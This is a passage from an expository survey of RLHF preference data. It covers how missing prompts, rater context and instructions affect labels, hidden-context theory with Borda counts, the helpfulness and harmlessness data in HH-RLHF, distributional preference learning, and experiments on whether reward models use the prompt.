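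Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, found changes in the opposite direction. They showed 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two separate groups, one of which also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine of which were toxic only in context. For instance, "Great argument!" can be sarcastic, depending on the message it answers. The amount of context probably doesn't explain the difference, because Xenos and colleagues also showed only one earlier comment and found that it mostly reduced perceived toxicity. Wikipedia editors may use more polite sarcasm and Twitter users more friendly swearing, but 13 comments are too few to be sure.

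A figure like 95% makes labels look very robust, mainly because most comments are harmless in any context. In the Wikipedia data, 20 comments were judged toxic by at least one group, and only 7 of those by both. Preference data have no similar majority of easy cases with the same label, because annotators choose between two attempts at the same task. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which suggests that many of these choices are close.

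### The person who asked and the person who judges

Search researchers have long studied whether someone other than the person who wrote a query can judge its results. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges weren't experts and hadn't written the topics. The groups agreed poorly about which documents were relevant, and this had a small but consistent effect on the scores and rankings of search systems. According to one version of the published abstract, bronze judges may be unable to replace the others, but according to the version listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to, with some caution.

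*Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* describes a later search competition with topics based on emails to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO staff were unavailable to judge the results, so the organizers used outside judges and tried to make up for their lack of knowledge by giving them the original email and the final reply the enquirer received. The reply helps an outsider understand the request, but it also reveals what the staff thought the answer was. Outside judges could then agree with the staff by looking for documents that resemble the reply, without understanding the request any better.

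Judges may also disagree more when a query is described more briefly. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had new judges reassess results for queries that averaged about eight words and had no further description. The overlap between the old and new judgments was 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies that gave judges a fuller description of what the searcher wanted. The new study also used four grades of relevance instead of two, and shorter documents than two of the three older studies, so the missing descriptions may explain only part of the difference.

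Even so, the ranking of search systems barely changed, with a correlation of about 0.90 between rankings based on different judges. This is less reassuring for preference training, because a ranking averages over many queries, so individual errors can cancel as long as they don't favour one system. A reward model has to learn which response suits each prompt, and an accurate average over all prompts doesn't provide that information.

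### Preferences that form during the choice

Context can shape a rater's preference as well as provide the information needed to apply it. Psychologists have found that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they put one together when asked, from whatever considerations are prominent at the time. Paul Slovic called this "the construction of preference". For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which describe the same facts.

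Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, demonstrated the effect of context with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors and say how much they would pay. Some saw both dictionaries and others saw only one.

The students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary with the torn cover. Those who saw only one offered an average of about $24 for the clean dictionary and $20 for the torn one. That difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was (p < 0.001).

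Hsee explains the reversal by how easily people can judge each feature. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries becomes meaningful only when students can compare it with another dictionary's. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues later reviewed many similar reversals and gave the same explanation.

In a preference pair, each response provides context for the other. A rater may not notice that an answer about antibiotics leaves out side effects until the other answer mentions them. Some conversion scripts later split the pair into one "good" and one "bad" record, which removes the comparison that revealed the omission. A rater shown the incomplete answer alone might well have approved of it. Most chatbot users also see only one answer at a time, so they may not notice the features that decide a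 comparison.

### Do inconsistent ratings mean that there was no preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this psychology to RLHF. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's answers without checking whether those answers express preferences. They distinguish four kinds of response. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no opinion, such as the political scientist Philip Converse's survey respondents, whose answers to the same question months apart were close to random. A *constructed preference* reflects real considerations but changes depending on which is most prominent. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading. A *genuine preference* stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

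Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to test whether a person gives similar items similar scores. In PRISM, people scored language models' responses from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were on the same scale. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

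An analysis of PRISM classified 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to the same response to the same prompt. It attributed 57% to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences and 9% to artifacts, and considered the remaining case a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

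In PluriHarms, one annotator gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, although the requests differed mainly in wording. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. If inconsistency were only random noise, it should have little effect on the average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

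This doesn't show that most preference labels are empty. The 57% is a share of the 44 PRISM cases, which were all inconsistent to begin with, not of all ratings. The classification also depended on the content. Greetings were treated as giving no basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for them are non-attitudes almost by definition.

The 36% figure for PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the other three pairs, where both prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. The link between consistency and harsher ratings may be partly due to the scale's upper limit, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

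Choices can also be more stable than scores. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still choose it over an insult every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality and probably reflect stable preferences, and that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A. The Bradley-Terry model would represent this preference as a score gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$.

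But two different kinds of people could produce that gap. One wavers and picks A three times out of four, whatever the situation. The other always picks A for students in a nutrition class and B for students in a business competition, but meets the first situation three times as often. The second person is consistent, but their choices look unstable if the record leaves out the student's situation. So before calling a rater inconsistent, one needs to know that the context was the same both times.

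Consistency doesn't prove that a label is right. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass any test that repeats the same question. They disagree about what the instructions mean, but someone who has only the labels could mistake this for a difference in values.

### Do raters read the prompt?

Context can only affect a choice if the rater reads it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what people read while choosing between responses. They blurred all the text except the part under the mouse cursor, a cheaper substitute for tracking eye movements. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

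People held the cursor over 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses long enough to read them, so the prompt got slightly more thorough attention, at least on the first pass. Neither figure should be near 100%, because readers normally skip words like "the". People returned to the prompt in 26% of trials, about as often as to the rejected response (25%) but less often than to the one they chose (38%). The words they skipped were mostly towards the end of a response, especially the rejected one, which suggests that they often decided before they finished reading it.

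In one example, a reader spent more time on the user's questions than on the assistant's long earlier reply. Someone who does this will know what the user asked but may miss that a new response repeats or contradicts the earlier one. Similarly, when Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more than one earlier comment, the annotators tended to ignore the context altogether, so the team had to add a question about the preceding comment to make them read it.

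These participants probably read more carefully than ordinary raters. They were told to read the dialogue and both responses carefully, the blurring slowed them down, and the study left out the longest tenth of items, which people are most likely to skim. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, nearly as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers. Agreement was not measurably related to how much of the text they read.

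Cursor tracking shows what people looked at, but not whether it affected their choice. To find that out, researchers would have to hide or replace the prompt, or have people compare answers to different prompts. For now, it's reasonable to assume that most raters know the question, but riskier to assume that they took in every turn of a long conversation. If no rater read an early turn, leaving it out of the record doesn't make the label less accurate.

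### Which labels survive a change of context

Whether a preference label still holds depends on which part of the context changes. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a rater prefers "Paris" to "Lyon". The user's age, job or health makes no difference to that label. But if the question becomes which French city is known for its silk industry, the label should reverse. When two responses differ in factual accuracy, removing details about the user therefore rarely changes which one is better, but replacing the prompt often does.

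Labels depend least on context when one response is worse for almost any request, for example because it is incoherent or stops mid-sentence. These labels still hold when the prompt and the user's situation are unknown, so a prompt-free reward can capture them. They do depend on the rater instructions, however, and Anthropic's red-teaming task would reverse any that are based on harmfulness.

Labels depend much more on context when both responses are competent and suit different people, as with a beginner's explanation and an expert's, or the two pizza essays. Anyone can easily write a context that reverses such a preference, but we can't infer from this how often real users' contexts would. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, realistic details led people to call more ties for two of the three model pairs without changing which model they preferred overall. For such responses, losing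 the user's context may exaggerate a preference more often than reverse it.

Pairs are also fragile when their meaning depends on earlier text. A recommendation may repeat a film that the user has already rejected, or an apparent insult may be a joke between friends. Without the earlier turns, a rater has to judge the text alone. In both the dialogue and Twitter studies, this shifted labels in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels without the context would repeat the error.

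## What does a model learn when part of the context is hidden from it?

A rater who reads the whole conversation can give a label that is right for that conversation. If the training data leaves out part of what the rater read, the model has to fit both that label and the labels from other situations that look the same in the data.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its users whether they like seeing information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, and the reward model isn't given anyone's income, the chatbot learns to mention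 the grants less. This helps most users a little but hurts the students who needed the money a lot.

The definition covers a deleted prompt, missing earlier turns, lost rater instructions and an unknown rater. It also covers things that no record could contain, such as a lapse of attention.

### Ranking by Borda count

Let $a$ be an alternative (for a language model, a response together with whatever text the model can see) and let $z$ be the hidden context. The rater's utility is $u(a,z)$, and the rater picks whichever alternative has the higher utility. The data only show how often $a$ beats $b$ across all the hidden situations:

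$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

with ties counted as half a win. A Bradley-Terry reward model has to turn these proportions into one score per alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks the alternatives by their *Borda count*, the average probability of winning against a member of the set $\mathcal A$ of alternatives:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal A} p(a,c)$$

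The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes a finite set of alternatives, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score function that can assign any value to any alternative. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, with weight $\lambda$, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score $\hat u(a)$ is zero, which gives

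$$\lambda \hat u(a) + \sum_{c \in \mathcal A} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal A} p(a,c) = |\mathcal A|\, BC(a)$$

Without the penalty, this means the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ must equal the number $a$ actually has. The predicted number is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every alternative, so a higher Borda count requires a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same ranking, with the average taken over whichever responses the dataset samples.

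Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context shifts each alternative's utility by an independent random amount from the same well-behaved distribution. Lapses of attention might roughly fit this condition. The nutrition class in the pizza example doesn't, because it raises the utility of one response and lowers that of the other.

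In such cases the learned ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average utility. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1 and 30% value it at −10, while an alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The option's average utility is −2.3. If each person chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the majority picks the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the option wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Making the minority's dislike a thousand times stronger would barely change that figure. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this kind of case to show that the loss to the population can be arbitrarily large.

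No training method can reliably determine from comparisons alone which option people value more on average. Suppose everyone values $a$ at 0. In one population, half the people value $b$ at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If people always choose the option they value more, both populations split evenly between $a$ and $b$. A method that uses only these choices must give the same ranking for both populations, so it will be wrong for at least one.

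### A third response can change the winner

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%. B beats A in 40% and C in all of them. Leaving out comparisons of a response with itself, which add the same amount to everyone, the Borda counts are

$$A: \frac{0.6+0.6}{2} = 0.6 \qquad B: \frac{0.4+1}{2} = 0.7 \qquad C: \frac{0.4+0}{2} = 0.2$$

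Fitting the Bradley-Terry model without a penalty gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores rank B first and predict that raters choose A over B 42% of the time, but raters actually do so 60% of the time. Raters also always choose B over C, and no set of three scores can reproduce all three proportions, because B has the same score in both comparisons.

If C is removed, A wins with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Both groups rank C directly below B, so C works like an inferior copy of B, and B gains more than A from comparisons with it. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists these "clone effects" among the weaknesses that preference learning inherits from Borda voting. A developer who generates several weak variations on one kind of answer could unknowingly raise the score of that kind of answer.

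Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated the utilities of the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, separately for different political groups, and then varied how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change for 136. These figures don't measure how often a typical preference dataset produces the wrong order, because they are based on survey answers and the researchers searched for sampling patterns that would cause a change.

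Many preference datasets contain only two responses to each prompt. With two alternatives, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, and no third response C can affect the result. But a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons with responses similar to C on other prompts may still affect how it scores A and B.

Averaging can also favour a compromise that few people strongly prefer. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Average utility is higher for short and long summaries than for medium ones, but medium beats each of them by about 50.3% to 49.7%. If the record showed which kind of user was judging, a model could give each group its preferred length.

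### Deleting or shuffling the prompt

The same averaging happens when the prompt is hidden. Suppose raters compare the same two answers to a question about interest rates, one short and one detailed, under two kinds of prompt. In 70% of cases the prompt shows that a beginner is asking, and raters prefer the short answer with probability 0.9. In the other 30% an expert is asking, and raters prefer the short answer with probability 0.2.

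If the prompts are deleted, the model sees the same pair every time, and the short answer wins with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

The model therefore predicts 0.69 for everybody. This is too low for beginners, though still above one half as it should be, while for experts the correct value is below one half. The learned score gap is $\log(0.69/0.31) \approx 0.80$, while the true gaps are 2.20 for beginners and −1.39 for experts. Averaged over everybody, the true gap is 1.12, so the model hasn't learned the average gap either.

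Now suppose the prompts are still in the dataset, but a share $e$ of the pairs has been joined to a prompt drawn at random from the whole collection. Among the records that now have an expert's prompt, a share $1-e$ is intact and a share $e$ comes from the general pool. The short answer's probability of winning under an expert's prompt becomes

$$(1-e)\times 0.2 + e \times 0.69 = 0.2 + 0.49e$$

and under a beginner's prompt it becomes $0.9 - 0.21e$.

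| Share reattached at random | Beginner's prompt | Expert's prompt | Score gap for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.30 | −0.86 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| 61% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The preference learned for experts flips when $0.2 + 0.49e$ passes one half, at $e \approx 0.61$, but the gap has already shrunk by more than a third when only 20% of the prompts are random. The beginners' preference never flips. Random reattachment pulls every group towards the pooled average, so it can only reverse a preference that is opposite to the pooled one, and here only the experts, who are the minority, have such a preference.

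The calculation assumes that the same two answers are equally likely under either prompt. If beginners' prompts produce this pair three times as often as experts' prompts, the pool contains many more beginners' judgments, so the short answer wins 81% of the pool's comparisons. Swapped records also make up a larger share of the records that end up under an expert's prompt, so the flip comes at $e \approx 0.29$ instead of 0.61.

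### When responses belong to their prompts

Most pairs of responses rarely occur under more than one prompt. Two essays about pizza, for example, occur almost only under a request for an essay about pizza. If a random join puts them under a question about parking fines, the false record contradicts nothing, because no correct record exists for that combination. No other record gives the same two essays a different label under the pizza request, either. A model with enough capacity could, in principle, fit the intact records exactly as before and separately learn a meaningless preference for the mismatched ones.

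The model could also learn to notice the mismatch. A response about pineapple under a question about parking is easy to spot, and the model might learn to judge such records on general quality while still using the prompt for the rest. The swapped records would then do less damage than the interest-rate example suggests. They would still replace records that could have taught the model how a response should fit its prompt, and each would still reward a preference based on the response alone. Which effect is larger depends on how the network generalizes, so it has to be measured in training experiments with swapped prompts rather than derived from theory.

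A model can't recognize guessed prompts this way because they usually fit the responses, and their errors are rarely random. Suppose someone has lost the prompts in the interest-rate example and guesses from the labels that a beginner was asking whenever the short answer won and an expert was asking whenever the detailed one did. These guesses are right 87% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8$), and they label 69% of the askers as beginners, close to the true 70%. But in the reconstructed data, beginners prefer the short answer 100% of the time and experts 0%, so the real disagreement within each group has disappeared.

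Random reattachment with the same 13% of wrong prompts would have given about 0.84 and 0.35. Random reattachment blurs the difference between the groups, while guessing from the label exaggerates it. Another systematic error is to always guess a beginner's question, in which case the model learns 0.69 for beginners and gets no expert prompts. More data does not reduce any of these errors.

### Two opposite instructions in HH-RLHF

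Losing the rater instructions can make a label less clear or even reverse its meaning. In the project behind HH-RLHF, for example, red-teaming workers had to pick the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues had noticed in early versions of the task that workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and this led to mistakes in the data.

Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, and one reply refuses while the other explains how. A worker asked to choose the more helpful reply, judging only usefulness, would click the explanation. A red-teaming worker asked to choose the more harmful reply would click it too. The two clicks are identical, so without the workers' instructions nobody could tell whether a click meant "more helpful" or "more harmful", and collecting more clicks of the same kind would not help.

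Later descriptions often leave this out. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes workers in the earlier project as labeling the response "deemed more helpful or harmless", depending on the task. This matches how Anthropic used the labels, but someone with only the raw clicks and this description would read every red-teaming click backwards. In the harmlessness part of the released files, "chosen" evidently means the less harmful reply, as Chehbouni and colleagues read it in their audit, so Anthropic must have reversed the clicks before release.

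Even with the direction corrected, "chosen" means something different in each part. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 chosen replies from the harmlessness data and judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the assistant refused for safety reasons or helpfully explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The auditors labelled the replies themselves, and another team might classify some differently, but a developer who assumes "chosen" means a good answer would be wrong about much of this data.

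The collection method contributed to this, because each conversation continued from the responses the worker picked, which made red-teaming conversations steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this is why their models learned to shut down harmful requests but had few examples of a more sophisticated response, such as explaining the danger and talking the user out of it.

The two objectives also conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data, it did significantly worse than chance on the other. Models trained on both could do well on both, and larger models did better. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters), but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion).

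Bai and colleagues suggest that one model can follow two instructions it is not given by first identifying which kind of data it has received and then scoring accordingly. The prompts make this easy because their topics differ. Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays among the topics of the helpfulness part, and digital piracy and alcohol among those of the harmlessness part. The only topic the two parts shared was general talk between a person and an assistant. The prompt can therefore roughly substitute for the lost instruction, and deleting the prompt as well would remove the best clue to which instruction the rater had followed.

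### Learning a range of scores

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first studied hidden context in HH-RLHF, their models could tell the helpfulness and harmlessness data apart by the prompts, so the labeling instruction wasn't really hidden. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. When GPT-3.5 labeled under the original instruction, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a model can't infer the instruction from the prompt, but it uses partly artificial labels.

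Their method, *distributional preference learning* (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten fixed score values. A wide range should mean that raters judged the response differently in different hidden situations.

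The $r^2$ measure summarizes the ranges as the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the method did detect the lost instruction. But 0.53 was the value for mixed data in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second. A single $r^2$ value therefore can't show whether a dataset combines different instructions. It has to be compared with the value for a similar dataset known to have only one.

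The researchers also tested the reward models on 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Each prompt had one safe reply and one harmful reply, and the researchers counted how often each model gave the harmful reply the higher score. They measured helpfulness separately on ordinary prompts. For DPL, they used either the average score or a cautious score that only 1% of the response's predicted scores fall below.

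| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| the same, cautious score | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| the same, cautious score | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

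The cautious score works because a jailbroken reply tends to be very good by one objective and very bad by the other, so its range of possible scores is wide and has a low bottom end. The standard model made 47 harmful choices out of 187. The categorical version, trained on the same data, made 25, and the mean-and-variance version made 38, a smaller drop that could partly be luck. Both versions did worse than the standard model when average scores were used, so the benefit comes from the caution. The researchers scored existing replies and did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so the effect on a finished system is unknown.

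DPL doesn't recover the missing instruction. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes its output as one distribution per response with the hidden variable averaged out. The model may learn that a lock-picking guide has a wide range of scores, but not that the high scores come from helpfulness raters and the low ones from harmlessness raters. It also treats the ranges of the two responses being compared as independent, although a single instruction affects both. A cautious score makes sense when the low scores represent danger, but it would penalize a good answer for beginners if the low scores came from experts who found the explanation too simple.

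Even the width of the range depends on the model's assumptions. In the interest-rate example, a win rate of 0.69 fits both a difference in means of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities, but only if the assumed shape of the distributions is about right.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a more general limit. When raters are anonymous and must choose one response, an even split looks the same whether everyone wavers, two camps firmly disagree, or nobody has a preference. Letting raters abstain reveals when they have no preference, and asking the same rater twice distinguishes wavering from firm disagreement.

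The same arithmetic applies to hidden prompts. Two labels for the interest-rate pair disagree 43% of the time if each comes from an independently drawn prompt, but only 22% of the time if both raters saw the same prompt. The difference measures how much the prompt mattered, and calculating it requires knowing only which labels share a prompt. Shirali and colleagues similarly use pairs of judgments by the same person to correct DPO. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead estimates the population's average preference from how long raters took to choose, assuming they are all equally cautious. Linked labels can show that a stable split exists, but identifying it as one between beginners and experts would require more information.

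## Do trained reward models use the prompt when they score a response?

A reward model can be trained with the correct prompt in every record and still learn not to use it, because the Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whether or not the prompt contributed to the change. Researchers test whether a trained model uses the prompt by deleting or swapping it, keeping the responses the same, and measuring how the scores change.

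### What the two tests can show

In the deletion test, the model scores the same responses with no prompt. If it does as well as before, the responses alone contained enough information for the task, but the model may still use a prompt when it has one. A worse result doesn't prove that the model uses the prompt, because a blank prompt is unlike most training data and could distort the scores for that reason alone.

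In the swap test, the model scores the responses with a prompt from another record. A model that ignores prompts would give the same scores, so any change shows that the prompt had some effect, though perhaps not a useful one.

The result also depends on whether one looks at single scores or at the gap between two. Using the earlier split of a reward into $f(x) + g(y) + h(x,y)$, replacing the prompt $x$ with $x'$ changes the score of one response by

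$$f(x') - f(x) + h(x',y) - h(x,y)$$

and changes the gap between two responses by

$$\big[h(x',y_1) - h(x',y_2)\big] - \big[h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big]$$

If the new prompt lowers both scores by 7, the gap between them stays the same. The prompt would then seem to matter a great deal judging by single scores, but not at all judging by the gap.

### Mathematics solutions without their question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran both tests on four reward models that estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were built on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the Llama models was an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. The other three were process reward models, which score each step, and the researchers used the last step's score.

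One study generated 32 solutions to each question from four datasets, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems. It then measured how much a 1.5B Skywork reward model's scores shifted after changes to the input. Deleting the question generally shifted the scores less than any other change, including deleting half of the solution. Substituting another question shifted them more. Changing the numbers in the original question had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, so the model must have been comparing the numbers in the solution with those in the question.

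They then tested best-of-N selection, in which one model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the Llama outcome reward model chose among eight solutions written by a small Llama 3.2 model.

| Question shown to the reward model | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right question | 43.2 | 74.7 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
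| None | 40.8 | 68.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Another question | 28.4 | 53.8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| No selection, one solution only | 31.4 | 54.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 |

On MATH500, selection without the question kept about 80% of the benefit of selection with it (9.4 of 11.8 points). The average across the four datasets was about 71%. This loss is larger than the paper's word "minor" suggests, though most of the benefit remained. When the question was replaced with a different one, the benefit disappeared. The MATH500 result then fell below the unselected result by 15 problems out of 500, which may only mean that the scores were no longer informative.

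Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. The deletion result fits this conclusion, but the swap result shows that the models don't ignore the question. If they did, the first three rows of the table would be identical.

A likely explanation is that solutions repeat much of the question. If a solution says "the train covers 120 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 50 km/h", a reader can find the mistake without seeing the question. But if the question shown is about the price of apples, every solution about trains looks wrong, so the scores no longer separate good solutions from bad ones.

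The effects were smaller for the Skywork models, partly because their selections improved accuracy less even with the right question. They chose among sixteen solutions by a 7B mathematics model that already averaged 64.4% with a single attempt. The 1.5B Skywork model raised this average to 66.5% with the right question, 66.1% with no question and 65.4% with a different one. The 7B Skywork model raised it to 67.4%, 67.2% and 64.5%, respectively.

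The 71% and 80% figures don't apply to human preferences. A mathematics solution contains much of the evidence for its own correctness, while nothing in the two pizza essays shows whether the student was preparing for a nutrition class or a business competition. Deleting the prompt should do more damage where the choice depended on what the user wanted. The difference between deleting the prompt and swapping it for another is more likely to hold for human preferences, since a wrong prompt can mislead any model that has learned to use prompts.

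### Score gaps that survive a change of prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on preference pairs from two of its training datasets. They replaced each pair's prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and recalculated the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The gaps remained centred near their original values.

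They explain this by the fact that most pairs of responses occur under only one prompt, which can also make swapped prompts less harmful in training. If the pizza pair appears once, with A chosen, the model can reduce its loss by learning that A beats B. Nothing in the data penalizes it for keeping that preference under every other prompt. The problem appears only when someone later asks for an essay for a business competition and the model still gives A the higher score.

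A gap that stays the same when the prompt is swapped isn't necessarily a mistake. Both pizza essays are useless as answers to a question about parking fines, and no rater has said which should score higher there, so a model that still prefers the better-written one isn't clearly wrong. Random swaps therefore show how much the gap depends on the prompt, but not how much it should.

### Separating the prompt-free part of a gap

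Mao and colleagues also propose a way to split a gap into a prompt-free part and the rest, which they call the prompt-related part. If each response's score were instead averaged over many prompts, one enormous score in a thousand could outweigh the other 999.

They average preferences instead. Their definition uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Preferences based on the prompt-related part must reveal nothing about which response the model favours on average across prompts. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the model's gap under prompt $x$. They prove that the prompt-free gap $\Delta_{\mathrm{free}}$ is then the number that satisfies

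$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x) - \Delta_{\mathrm{free}}\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the average runs over the prompts that could have produced these two responses. After subtracting $\Delta_{\mathrm{free}}$, the model favours neither response on average.

The left side falls steadily as $\Delta_{\mathrm{free}}$ rises, so a binary search can find the solution. In the earlier example of a short and a detailed answer about interest rates, the gap in favour of the short answer is 2.20 for beginners, who make up 70% of users, and −1.39 for experts. If the search starts between −4 and 4, the midpoint, 0, gives an average of 0.69, which is above one half, so the solution must be larger than 0. Trying 2 gives 0.39, so it must be smaller than 2. Trying 1 gives 0.56, and further halving leads to about 1.40. Subtracting this from each gap leaves prompt-related gaps of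 0.80 for beginners and −2.79 for experts.

The difficulty is knowing how likely each prompt is to have produced the responses. If a developer generated the responses with a model they can run, they can calculate those probabilities. For ordinary datasets, Mao and colleagues choose a fixed weight $p$ for the true prompt and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly sampled prompts.

The choice of $p$ can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a model has a gap of 3 under the true prompt and 0 under all the others, so its preference depends entirely on the prompt. With $p = 0.1$, the equation gives a prompt-free gap of about 0.2. With $p = 0.5$ it gives 1.5, and with $p = 0.9$ about 2.8. At $p = 1$, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues defend as a pessimistic estimate. The result can therefore help rank the pairs in one dataset, but it isn't an absolute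 measure of how far a model ignores prompts.

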